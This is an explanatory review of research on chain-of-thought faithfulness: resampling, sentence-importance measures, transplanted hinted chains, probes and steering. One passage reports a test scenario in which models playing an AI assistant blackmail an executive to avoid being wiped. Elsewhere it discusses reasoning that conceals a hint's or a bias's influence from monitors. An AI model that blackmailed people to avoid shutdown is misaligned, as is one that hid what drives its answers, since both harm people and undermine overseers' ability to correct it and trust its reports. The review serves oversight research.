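Suppose that 60 of 100 chains for the hinted Saturn question end in Saturn, and that 54 of those 60 mention Saturn's flattened shape (illustrative numbers). Whether this supports the stated reason depends on how often the other 40 chains also mention the flattening. If 34 of them do and then choose another planet, chains for this question tend to mention the flattening whichever planet they choose, so it has little to do with the answer.

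*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) found a pattern like this. Eight models received 200 factual questions, each with a document that gave a wrong answer, for example that the Japanese astronomer Tsutomu Seki is a politician. One prompt presented the document as a source the user had found. Another told the model to rely on its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. In 71 cases a model gave opposite answers under the two prompts.

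To compare the reasoning in each pair, Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "the document says" and converted the texts to sentence embeddings, vectors that point in similar directions when texts have similar meanings. Cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, averaged 0.784 for pairs with opposite answers, 0.817 for pairs with the same answer, and 0.140 for random pairs about different questions. On the Seki question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same three facts both times, that he is an astronomer, co-discovered a comet in 1965, and teaches guitar. It then partly accepted "politician" under one prompt and rejected it under the other.

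The facts a model recites may therefore not determine its answer. The similarity score can't show much more than that, because it depends strongly on topic, and two texts about Seki will score high even if they differ by one short remark. The pairs also aren't strictly fresh samples, because they came from two different prompts, mostly with the software set to always pick the most probable token. GPT-4o was an exception, because its reasoning reliably changed with its answer. For the three models that expose their internal reasoning, that reasoning differed more between opposite answers than the explanation written for the user did (a similarity of 0.709 against 0.787), mainly because of Gemini 2.5 Flash.

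Agreement between samples is better established as a sign of correctness. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) cut each chain of thought after 75% of its tokens, had the model regenerate the rest, and checked whether it reached the same answer. On a set of difficult science problems, GPT-OSS-120B reproduced 66.0% of its correct answers and 22.3% of its wrong ones. Across five models and four sets of problems, this signal separated correct from wrong chains with an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.80, and it beat the alternatives in 15 of 20 comparisons.

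Prefix consistency does not measure faithfulness. If a model's answer is fixed before it starts reasoning, it will produce that answer every time, whatever reasoning it writes. A chain of thought can also accurately record a mistake that the model does not repeat in the next sample.

Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, tried to measure both properties on 100 school maths problems. Mehta used a crude test, counting a chain as faithful if the model gave a different answer when it had to answer immediately. With a majority vote over five samples instead of one, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 78% to 90% while its faithfulness score barely changed. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy fell slightly, but its faithfulness score rose from 0.270 to 0.891. That rise is suspicious because the score is the share of individual chains that pass the test, so drawing more chains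 should make it more precise without changing it much. The study is weak evidence about how agreement relates to faithfulness.

Even a reason that appears in every sample may be a rationalization. Samples from one prompt share the model's weights and every word of the prompt, including the professor's opinion, and differ only in their random draws. If that opinion pushes the model towards Saturn, and flattening is the most obvious point in Saturn's favour, nearly every chain will mention flattening. More samples will give a more precise estimate of how often flattening is mentioned, but will not show what caused the answer.

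A sentence in the reasoning can also closely predict the model's answer while barely affecting it. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview job applicants. When the model wrote "Therefore, the answer is no", it answered no 99% of the time, but the sentence had almost no causal effect because the earlier reasoning had already determined the answer.

### Taking a sentence out

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measure a sentence's importance by what happens to the final answer without it. Earlier researchers had often interrupted the model after each sentence and forced it to answer. This undervalues early steps. A plan may lead reliably to the right answer, but a model that has to answer immediately after stating the plan has had no chance to carry it out. Bogdan and colleagues let the model finish its reasoning instead:

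1. Split one chain of thought into sentences $S_1, \dots, S_M$ and choose a sentence $S_i$.
2. Keep everything before $S_i$ and generate 100 rollouts. Each starts with a new sentence $T_i$ in place of $S_i$.
3. Keep everything up to and including $S_i$ and generate another 100 rollouts.
4. From the rollouts in step 2, discard those where $T_i$ means much the same as $S_i$.
5. Compare the final answers in the two sets.

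The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{KL}\left[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A_{S_i})\,\right], \qquad D_{KL}[P \| Q] = \sum_a P(a)\ln\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

Here $A'_{S_i}$ is the final answer without the sentence, $A_{S_i}$ is the final answer with it, and $\not\approx$ means "differs in meaning from".

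Suppose that, for the Saturn question without the professor, 35 of 100 rollouts end in B when they keep the sentence about flattening, and 20 of 100 when they replace it. With all other answers grouped together, the importance is 0.20 ln(0.20/0.35) + 0.80 ln(0.80/0.65), or about 0.054. Identical distributions would give zero. The measure gives the size of a change but not its direction, so reporting the two percentages as well is useful. It also becomes infinite if some answer occurs without the sentence but never with it. This can easily happen in small samples, so zero counts need an adjustment.

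Step 4 is needed because a model often writes the same thing again when resampled. Bogdan and colleagues treated two sentences as different if their cosine similarity was below 0.8, the median in their data. Calculations tended to change little, because the preceding text left few alternatives, while plans varied more. The estimate is unreliable if fewer than about ten replacements differ in meaning from the original.

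They applied the method to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, using ten maths problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect chain of thought. The most influential sentences set out a plan or went back on an earlier step, often beginning with "Wait". Calculations had less influence, although the forced-answer method ranks them highest.

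One problem asks how many binary digits the hexadecimal (base-16) number 66666 has. Each of its five digits corresponds to four binary digits, so the model was initially working toward an answer of 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero does not count. The rollouts became less and less accurate from sentence 6 to sentence 12. In sentence 13 the model decided to convert the number to decimal first, and accuracy rose sharply. The later arithmetic that produces 19 follows from that decision. Forcing an answer at sentence 13 does not show the decision's importance, because the model has not yet calculated anything.

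Twenty chains from ten problems are a small basis for general claims about sentence types. A second model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, showed a similar pattern on the same problems.

### Ideas that come back

Suppose a researcher removes the sentence about Saturn's flattened shape, and three sentences later the model writes that Saturn bulges at the equator. The answer stays the same, so the removed sentence looks unimportant, although the model is still using the idea.

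Macar and colleagues therefore remove an idea repeatedly. They resample from the sentence and search the new text for the closest match in meaning. If the match is close enough, they resample again from that point. They stop when no close match appears, and the number of rounds the idea survives is its resilience. They then calculate importance from only those rollouts where the idea never returns:

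$$\text{importance}{+}{+}(S_i) = D_{KL}\left[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid \forall j \geq i: T_j \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A_{S_i})\,\right]$$

The condition now covers every later sentence $T_j$, where the original formula covered only the replacement $T_i$.

Their main test is the blackmail scenario. The model plays Alex, an AI assistant with access to a company's emails. It learns that an executive is having an affair and will wipe it at 5 pm. The researchers took 20 chains of thought from each of four models, choosing ones that led to blackmail, and generated 100 rollouts per sentence. A judge model sorted the outcomes into six classes, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

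Every type of sentence appeared about equally important under the original formula, but with the corrected one, sentences that formed a plan stood out and statements of self-preservation scored only about 0.001 to 0.003. Two samples of 100 rollouts from identical distributions will differ by about 0.01 on average by chance, even with only two possible outcomes. Self-preservation statements were also the easiest to remove, disappearing after roughly one to four rounds. This result is more striking because the labelling rules counted plans that emphasised survival as self-preservation.

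The high score for plans is not very surprising. A rollout with no mention of a plan to threaten the executive is unlikely to end with a threat, so selecting such rollouts almost guarantees a difference in outcome.

The low score for self-preservation is also limited evidence, because removing a sentence leaves the shutdown emails in the prompt, just as removing a sentence about Saturn leaves the professor's hint. The model could respond to the threat without writing about survival. Macar and colleagues call the result a null finding and do not claim to have settled whether self-preservation plays a part inside the model.

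### Handwritten and resampled edits

Many earlier experiments tested a chain of thought by inserting or replacing sentences by hand. If the answer stayed the same, researchers couldn't be sure that the reasoning had little influence, because the model may have ignored a sentence that didn't fit.

Macar and colleagues compared such edits with on-policy ones, which use text the model could plausibly have written at that point. They inserted sentences that, for example, expressed doubt, raised an ethical concern or suggested an alternative. Some were handwritten, and others came from a different model or from the same model in another context. For the on-policy edits, they resampled at the chosen position and kept the sentences with the intended meaning.

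In the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing, the handwritten and borrowed sentences had almost no effect on the final decision. Resampled sentences had larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated the behaviour. The text just after the insertion also differed. The table gives the share of insertions that the model passed over without visible reaction.

| Source of the inserted sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | Maths |
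|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 14.0% | 9.2% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 25.7% | 24.2% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 17.8% | 22.5% |
| Resampled at that point | 11.4% | 7.1% | 32.3% |

The order reversed on maths problems, where the model ignored resampled sentences most often. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context. The advantage of resampling therefore applies to decisions like those above and may not extend to every task. Part of the advantage may also come from content, since a sentence sampled at that point can refer to the plan under discussion, while a stock phrase such as "But I'm not sure" cannot. Still, a handwritten edit that leaves a decision unchanged is, on its own, poor evidence that the reasoning had no effect.

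### Moving a hinted chain into an unhinted prompt

Resampling can also show whether a hint's influence has entered the text. Macar and colleagues used 40 exam-style questions on which a hint had shifted the answers of a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. For each question they picked one chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then transplanted it, piece by piece, into a prompt that contained no hint:

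1. Cut the chain after sentence $i$.
2. Put the question, without the hint, in front of the remaining text.
3. Generate 100 rollouts and record how often they give the hinted answer.
4. Repeat for every $i$ from the first sentence to the last.

As an illustration, the model might answer B to the Saturn question 15% of the time with no transplanted text, 25% after the sentence about giant planets spinning fastest, 45% after the one about flattening, and 95% after the conclusion. The professor doesn't appear in any of these prompts, so any increase must come from the transplanted text.

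The real curves usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible for most of the change. The hint also made the model less likely to reconsider, and the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in hinted chains. Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning. At each step the model chooses which fact to recall, how to present it and whether to go back. The hint slightly biases many of those choices, so a monitor looking for one false statement may not find any.

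The gradual shape of the rise is more informative than the rise itself. The rise was almost certain because the researchers had selected chains that ended in the hinted answer, and the last sentences of a chain usually state its answer.

*Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning*, an independent follow-up, removed duplicate questions from the original data and transplanted the same chains into two smaller models. The share of hinted answers rose from 29% to 93% in a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and from 31% to 77% in Qwen3-1.7B. As a control, it also transplanted correct chains written without a hint. These had a similar effect, raising the share of correct answers from 33% to 91% in the DeepSeek model and from 36% to 84% in Qwen3-1.7B.

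Models therefore tend to continue whatever argument they receive, biased or not. When Qwen3 did not follow a transplanted chain, it usually already favoured a different answer. A transplant shows that a text can lead a model to the same answer in a new prompt, but researchers need to compare runs with and without the hint to show that the hint shaped the text.

### Unfaithful or incomplete

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint experiment does not distinguish unfaithfulness from incompleteness. Any short text leaves out most of a model's computation. A hint can also change which steps the model writes, and those steps can then help produce the answer.

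They test this by splitting the hint's effect in two. Let $x$ be the question without the hint and $x_h$ the question with it. Let $c$ and $c_h$ be the chains of thought the model writes for each, and $p_h$ the probability it gives to the hinted answer. Then

$$\text{NDE} = \mathbb{E}\left[p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)\right]$$

$$\text{NIE} = \mathbb{E}\left[p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)\right]$$

The natural direct effect (NDE) is measured by adding the hint to the prompt but keeping the chain of thought the model wrote without it. The natural indirect effect (NIE) is measured by leaving the hint out of the prompt but using the chain the model wrote with it, as in a complete transplant.

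As an illustration, suppose that in the Saturn case the probability of B is 0.10 with the original prompt and chain. Adding only the professor's opinion to the prompt raises it to 0.25, and replacing only the original chain with the hinted one raises it to 0.55. The direct effect is 0.15 and the indirect effect is 0.45, so most of the professor's influence comes through the hinted chain, which never mentions the professor.

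With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero for all three small models on all three datasets. The direct effect was larger than the indirect effect for Gemma-3-4B on two datasets, while the indirect effect was larger for Llama-3-8B on two datasets. The direct effect generally dominated when the prompt's metadata gave the answer away, and the indirect effect generally dominated when black squares marked the suggested option. The larger Qwen3-32B had a negative indirect effect with the metadata hint, meaning that the chains written under that hint made the hinted answer less likely.

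Macar and colleagues found a similar pattern in their hiring experiment, where the résumés were identical except for the applicant's name. In a regression, the statements that appeared in the reasoning accounted for an average of 77.5% of the difference between the decisions for Black women and White men. Chains of thought in such experiments almost never mention ethnicity or gender. The estimate is correlational, and the mediation was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés.

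Zaman and Srivastava also asked whether a model would mention the hint if it had more chances. Out of $n$ samples that follow the hint, suppose $c$ mention it (here a count, where above it was a chain of thought). The probability that at least one of $k$ randomly chosen samples mentions it is

$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

averaged over questions. With the professor hint, this reached almost 0.9 for Gemma-3-4B at $k = 16$, but stayed below 0.5 for the two Llama models. With the other two hints, extra samples made little difference to any of the three. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign that many of the single chains were incomplete rather than unfaithful.

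That inference is weak because different mention rates could explain the contrast between hints. If a model mentions the professor hint in only 10% of its chains, the chance of at least one mention in 16 chains is 81%, but someone who reads a single chain would still usually see no mention of the professor. A hint that the model almost never mentions would produce a flat curve. The judge model was also unreliable. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones, so some hints counted as unmentioned may have been in the text.

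The evidence from the indirect effect is stronger, and it narrows the charge of unfaithfulness. If the professor influenced the answer through the argument about flattening, then the text helped produce the answer. In the terms that Barez and colleagues use, the text is causally relevant but incomplete. It still omits the professor's influence, so a reader can't use it to tell whether the professor swayed the model.

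A positive indirect effect also does not show that the stated argument is sound or that it was the part that mattered. A chain of thought that concludes "so the answer is B" pushes the model towards B however poor its arguments are. Zaman and Srivastava claim only that a missing mention is not enough to prove a chain of thought unfaithful, not that all chains of thought are faithful.

### Sampling error and cost

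Every percentage in these tests is an estimate. In the earlier example, 20 of 100 rollouts ended in B without the sentence about flattening and 35 of 100 with it. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.20 \times 0.80}{100} + \frac{0.35 \times 0.65}{100}} \approx 0.062$$

so the gap of 0.15 is about 2.4 standard errors. If the sentence had no effect, a gap at least this large would appear about 1.6% of the time. This is fairly good evidence for a sentence chosen in advance. But a researcher who tests all 50 sentences in a chain should expect about one such gap by chance, and should confirm the most important-looking sentence with a new set of rollouts.

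Discarding replacements with the same meaning makes the estimate less precise. If only 50 of the 100 replacements remain and the percentages stay the same, the gap falls to 2.0 standard errors. If ten remain, it falls to 1.1.

Even if 100 rollouts contain no mention of the professor, the true rate of mentions could be nearly 3%, because an event with a 3% probability has about a 5% chance of never occurring in 100 rollouts. If 1,000 rollouts contain no mention, the upper bound is about 0.3%.

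Extra rollouts also can't make up for a small number of chains. A thousand rollouts from one chain of thought give a precise result for that chain, but another chain for the same question may rely on a different argument.

The method needs more computation as the reasoning gets longer. At 100 rollouts per sentence, a chain of 50 sentences needs 5,000 rollouts rather than 10,000, because the rollouts that keep one sentence also serve as the ones that replace the next. The chains in Bogdan and colleagues' study averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, so a full analysis of one such chain would take about 14,400 rollouts and roughly 30 million tokens. Macar and colleagues consider the method better suited to studying a model offline than to monitoring it in use.

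Researchers can save rollouts by testing only a few sentences, such as the one that introduces the main argument. In the hiring experiment, Macar and colleagues generated 500 chains for each version of a résumé and took one rollout per sentence. They then averaged the effects of similar sentences. This method gives little information about any single chain, but it reliably estimates the effect of a type of statement that appears in many chains.

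Other methods work without generating new reasoning. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) estimates how earlier parts of a chain affected a particular later sentence as the model wrote it. Resampling can't measure this directly because it replaces the later text.

In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) keep the whole response fixed and compare the probabilities the model gives to each next token with and without a suggestion in the prompt. This removes the random variation between samples, but a fixed response cannot show what other reasoning the model might have produced. When two small models didn't acknowledge the suggestion, the researchers traced much of its influence to activations at the question and at filler tokens, which carry little meaning. The suggestion changed how the models framed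 their justifications and sometimes changed the final answer.

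## Following the model's answer with a probe while it reasons

Resampling one long chain of thought can take thousands of rollouts. A probe needs far less compute because it uses activations that the model computes anyway, and it can estimate the model's final answer after every token. If the probe can predict the answer while the question still appears open in the text, the activations carry information about the answer before the text reveals it.

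### Building a probe

1. Run the model on many questions, and save each chain of thought with its final answer.
2. Feed each complete text through the model once more and record the activations at chosen layers and tokens. The activations at a token depend only on the text up to that token, so one pass recovers every intermediate state.
3. Label each recording with the option the model eventually chose, whether or not it was correct.
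4. Fit a classifier that predicts the label from the activations.
5. Test it on new questions. If parts of the same chain appear in both the training and the test data, the probe can score well just by recognising the question.

The simplest classifier is a linear probe, which looks at the activation vector $x$ of a single token. For a choice between two outcomes, it usually takes the form of logistic regression:

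$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w^\top x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The probe multiplies each number in the vector by a positive or negative weight from $w$, adds the products and $b$, and uses $\sigma$ to turn the total into a probability. A total of 0 gives 0.5, and a total of 2 gives about 0.88. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to make the observed labels as probable as possible. Esakkiraja and colleagues trained one such probe for each combination of layer and position, using about every fourth layer and nine positions from just before the reasoning to just after it.

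A long chain of thought may hold information about the answer at only a few tokens, and a probe that sees one token will usually miss it. An attention probe takes in all $n$ tokens so far and learns which ones to weigh most. In the basic version of the formula given by Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*,

$$f(X) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j\,(v^\top x_j), \qquad a_j = \frac{\exp(q^\top x_j)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \exp(q^\top x_i)}$$

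The learned vector $q$ sets how much each token counts, and $v$ sets what that token contributes to the score. If three tokens have $q$-scores of 0, 0 and 3, the third receives 91% of the weight. With four answer options, the probe needs a separate $v$ for each. Kramár and colleagues, who used probes to detect harmful requests, found that attention probes raised too many false alarms on long inputs. They got better results by using the highest token score instead of a weighted average.

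Boppana and colleagues cut their training texts at random points so that their attention probes would work at any stage of the reasoning. On new MMLU questions, the best probe for DeepSeek-R1 predicted the model's final answer with 88% accuracy, averaged over all positions in the text. The best single-token linear probe reached only 32%, compared with 25% for guessing among four options. The same attention probe scored between 25% and 88% depending on the learning rate and the penalty on large weights, so a probe with near-chance accuracy may just be badly trained.

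### Three estimates of the same answer

A probe's accuracy has to be compared with what the text reveals at the same point. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana and colleagues, most of them at the interpretability company Goodfire, made three predictions of the final answer at each step of the reasoning:

- The attention probe predicts it from the activations so far.
- Forced answering cuts the reasoning off, inserts the beginning of an answer, and records the probabilities the model gives to A, B, C and D.
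- A chain-of-thought monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the question and the partial text and infers which option the model is leaning towards. Its instructions forbid it to solve the question itself and tell it to reply "N/A" if the text shows no clear direction.

Performativity is the gap between what the first two methods can predict and what the monitor can infer:

$$\text{gap}(t) = \text{Acc}_{\text{probe}}(t) - \text{Acc}_{\text{monitor}}(t)$$

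Here $t$ is the position in the text, and accuracy means agreement with the model's eventual answer. Forced answering can take the probe's place in the formula. Boppana and colleagues summarise a whole set of questions in one number, the performativity rate, by comparing how steeply the two accuracy curves rise and averaging the difference over the length of the reasoning. For illustration, if the probe stays at 90% while the monitor climbs steadily from 45% to 90%, the rate is about 0.45. If both rise together, it is near zero.

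| Model and questions | Rate, probe against monitor | Rate, forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

On the MMLU questions, which mostly test recall, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the start, and the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started with low accuracy and improved gradually. The probes were trained only on MMLU, which could have made them worse at detecting early answers on GPQA-Diamond. But forced answering, which needs no training, gave nearly the same result for DeepSeek-R1.

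The size of the gap depends partly on the monitor's instructions. A reader who knew the subject could often guess the model's answer to an easy question without seeing any reasoning, but the monitor was not allowed to guess, and an "N/A" never matches the final answer. The gap therefore measures how much the text has disclosed, and it would be smaller if the monitor guessed more often.

Difficulty also depends on the model. Among smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1, the best probes averaged 55% on MMLU for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 73% for the 32-billion-parameter one. The gap between probe and monitor was also smaller, especially in the first half of the reasoning. A small model may have to work through the options on a question that a large model can answer from memory.

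Two of DeepSeek-R1's responses show the contrast. Asked what the term "New World Order" meant, the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe's confidence in one option was above 90% from the end of the prompt onward. On a question about what a line of code prints in Python 3, the probe first favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence in that answer grew to 90% as the model reviewed the options. At step 38 the model wrote that the two versions differ, and both the text and the probe switched to another option.

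### Second thoughts and early stopping

A word such as "Wait" suggests that the model is reconsidering, but it could also be a habit of style. Boppana and colleagues had a monitor mark every step where the model backtracked, had a sudden realisation or questioned its earlier reasoning. They then separated out the responses in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. Of DeepSeek-R1's 522 MMLU responses, 215 met this condition, and these contained 0.020 such moments per step, compared with 0.045 in the rest. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 0.053 and 0.096.

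These moments are therefore about half as frequent when the probe is confident throughout. A difficult question could both lower the probe's confidence and make the model write "Wait" more often, so this difference does not show that each "Wait" marks a real change of direction. Whether such moments occurred close to jumps in the probe's estimate varied with the model, the question set and the size of the window used for the comparison.

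If the answer is predictable early, software can stop the reasoning as soon as the probe is confident and output the probe's answer. This works only if the probe is well calibrated, meaning that answers it gives 95% confidence are right about 95% of the time. With a threshold of 95%, Boppana and colleagues report these results:

| Model | Tokens saved on MMLU | Share of accuracy kept on MMLU | Tokens saved on GPQA-Diamond | Share of accuracy kept on GPQA-Diamond |
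|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 97% | 33% | 101% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 95% | 26% | 98% |

Most of the skipped text made little difference to accuracy, but it made some on MMLU, so continuing to reason can improve accuracy even when the model is already fairly confident. Boppana and colleagues say explicitly that they don't use "performative" to mean deceptive.

Developers could also train models to produce less of this text. *Drop the Act* (2026) describes one attempt, which used a probe during reinforcement learning. On a set of programming problems, the measured share of performative reasoning fell from 0.267 to 0.076. The effect on accuracy was unclear. The best score during training rose from 0.30 to 0.37, but the final model solved slightly fewer of the 131 test problems than one trained without the probe.

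### The same pattern in nine models

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for early answers in nine open-weight models on seven sets of reasoning problems. They used the logit lens, which needs no trained probe. It applies the model's own output layer to activations from earlier layers to see which token they make most likely. They counted the model as committed once the correct answer's probability passed 0.3, and checked at every step whether that answer had already appeared in the text.

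The two signals agreed on 61.9% of steps on average, ranging from 4% to 92% depending on the model and task. The remaining 38% is not an estimate of performative reasoning, because it includes steps where the text had stated the answer but the logit lens did not show it. The method also counts the correct answer as stated when the model is only listing the options, and it tracks the correct answer, which may not be the one the model chooses.

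Their experiments on the text give stronger evidence. Of 168,302 mismatches, 58.0% fell into a category where the internal signal barely changed while the text continued. When they replaced the text at steps that fell only into this category, accuracy changed by 0.2 percentage points. Replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered accuracy more. Many passages that look like deliberation therefore contribute little to the answer, which supports the main finding of *Reasoning Theater* by a different method.

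Boppana and colleagues found that reasoning tracked the internal answer most closely on difficult questions. Li, Yang and colleagues found the worst agreement on tasks where written reasoning helped most (a correlation of −0.42), though much of that correlation comes from one planning task, ProsQA. These findings seem to conflict, but both could be true, because a model may need to write several steps to find an answer and still have it internally a few steps before stating it.

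### Answers decoded before any reasoning

A probe can sometimes predict a model's answer before the model has written anything. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested this in five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, using activations from the colon in "Let's think step by step:". The probe was the average activation before "yes" answers minus the average before "no" answers. It predicted the eventual answer with an AUROC of at least 0.98 for spotting anachronisms and judging social behaviour, but only 0.69 to 0.88 for logical deduction, where written reasoning improved accuracy most.

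Esakkiraja and colleagues found similar results for the decision to call an external tool. Before the first reasoning token, the probe's AUROC was above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks. It fell sharply about 5% of the way into the reasoning and was close to 1 by the end. The probe's early prediction matched its final prediction in just over 80% of cases.

The linear probe in Boppana and colleagues' *Reasoning Theater* failed, but these linear probes worked, probably because their task was easier. Each worked at one fixed position and detected a distinction that means the same thing in every question, such as plausible or implausible. The *Reasoning Theater* probe had to work at every position and identify a letter from A to D, which stands for something different in each question.

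### A timeline for the Saturn question

The hinted Saturn question shows what an early prediction can mean. Before the model has written its first token, every run of the same prompt has the same activations, apart from tiny numerical differences. A probe therefore has to give the same estimate for all of them. If the model answers B in 60 of 100 hinted runs, a well-calibrated probe should start at about 0.60, or at about 0.15 if the hint is absent. One hinted run might then develop like this (all values are illustrative):

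| Latest text | Probe's probability of B | Forced answer's probability of B | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning yet | 0.60 | 0.55 | N/A |
| The giant planets spin fastest | 0.66 | 0.60 | N/A |
| Fast spin flattens a planet at the poles | 0.80 | 0.71 | N/A |
| Saturn is the most flattened planet | 0.94 | 0.92 | B |
| So the answer is B | 0.99 | 0.99 | B |

After the second sentence of the reasoning, the probe gives B a probability of 0.80, before the text has named a planet. B was four times as likely at the start as it would have been without the professor, although the text seems to be an open comparison.

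The reasoning is still not performative from the first token, because the other 40 runs started from the same activations and ended in a different answer. The runs differed only in the text the model sampled. On a question that the model answers the same way in 99 of 100 runs, the probe could start at 0.99, and the sampled text would have much less effect on the answer.

A calibrated probe estimates what resampling would show, using little compute. If it gives B a probability of 0.80 after the second sentence, about 80 of 100 rollouts from that point should end in B, and researchers can check this on a few chains. Forced answering instead measures the answer the model would give if it had to stop there.

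A probe can also predict B just because the prompt recommends it. It may have learned to do this if its training questions contained hints that the model usually followed. Researchers can test for this by putting a hint in every test question and checking whether the probe can distinguish hints the model followed from hints it ignored. A probe that predicts the model's answer may still be unable to detect whether a hint influenced that answer.

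### Information that the model may not use

The main objection to probes is that activations can contain information that doesn't affect what the model does. The activations for the Saturn question reflect the topic, the wording and the length of the text so far, and a probe can use any of these that happen to correlate with the answer. Researchers have several tests for this, which rule out different errors.

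A control task tests whether the probe is learning the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to identify parts of speech such as nouns and verbs from an older language model's activations. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe on those. The random labels say nothing about grammar, so the probe could succeed only by memorising which word had which label. They define

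$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5 points, so its real-task score was much weaker evidence about the activations. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random labels don't resemble real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so a probe that only memorises each word's label does best.

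*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which states from a chain of thought will recover the answer when patched into the model. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could beat chance by learning position alone. The paper uses two controls to test for this. The first gives all states at the same position one random label, which a probe can learn only by working out the position. The second shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The probes' AUROC exceeded that of the second control by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they were using more than position.

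Label permutation tests whether the result could be due to chance. Researchers shuffle the labels many times, retrain the probe each time, and count how often it does as well as the real one. If they chose the best of many layers for the real probe, they have to do the same for the shuffled ones. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, therefore compute

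$$T = \max_{\ell} \text{AUROC}_\ell, \qquad p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T^{(b)} \geq T^{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

where $\ell$ runs over the layers, $B$ is the number of shuffles, $T^{(b)}$ is the best score in shuffle $b$ and $T^{\text{obs}}$ is the best score with the real labels. With 200 shuffles, the smallest possible $p$ is 1/201, or about 0.005.

Boppana and colleagues trained one attention probe on random labels, and it scored 28%, close to chance. They conclude that their real probe reads out an answer rather than working it out. The result rules out some faults in the procedure, but even a powerful probe can't learn anything from random labels that applies to new questions, so the test can't show whether the real probe works out part of the answer itself. Forced answering is better evidence on this point because the model has to produce the answer.

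### Steering as a test of use

None of these controls shows that the model uses the information. To test that, researchers change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes. In steering, they add a multiple of the probe's direction $v$ while the model is running:

$$x' = x + \alpha v$$

If $v$ carries the decision, a positive $\alpha$ should push the model towards one answer and a negative $\alpha$ towards the other. But any large enough disturbance can change an answer, so the test also needs to compare $v$ with vectors of the same length in other directions.

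At the highest steering strength, Esakkiraja and colleagues changed between 11% and 79% of tool-use decisions in reasoning mode, while steering with a direction from an unrelated true/false task changed none. In one case, a user asked to hear the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool was for setting the volume. The unsteered model explained that it couldn't play music, but when steered, it decided in its reasoning to set the volume to 100.

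Cox and colleagues also changed models' answers more often by steering along the probe's direction than along random directions orthogonal to it. Some steered models invented facts to support the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, while others stated correct facts and drew a conclusion that did not follow. But the researchers steered at every generated token, including the answer itself, so part of the effect may have bypassed the reasoning. Steering had little effect on the one reasoning model they tested.

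Li, Yang and colleagues tried to remove the answer's direction instead. This changed whether the model was right in up to 55% of cases for one model and task, measured on 20 questions at the strongest of several settings. At settings above 1, their formula reverses the component along that direction, which is a stronger intervention than removing it.

Steering a model along a probe's direction often fails even when the probe is nearly perfect. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) tested six sizes of the Pythia model at eight stages of training. The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.99 almost everywhere, but in 43 of the 48 combinations of size and stage, steering along their direction had no more effect than steering in random directions. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) split activations into thousands of components and removed some of those that a truth probe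 relied on. Removing components that the model's output was also sensitive to changed 13% to 27% of its true/false answers. Removing those that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%.

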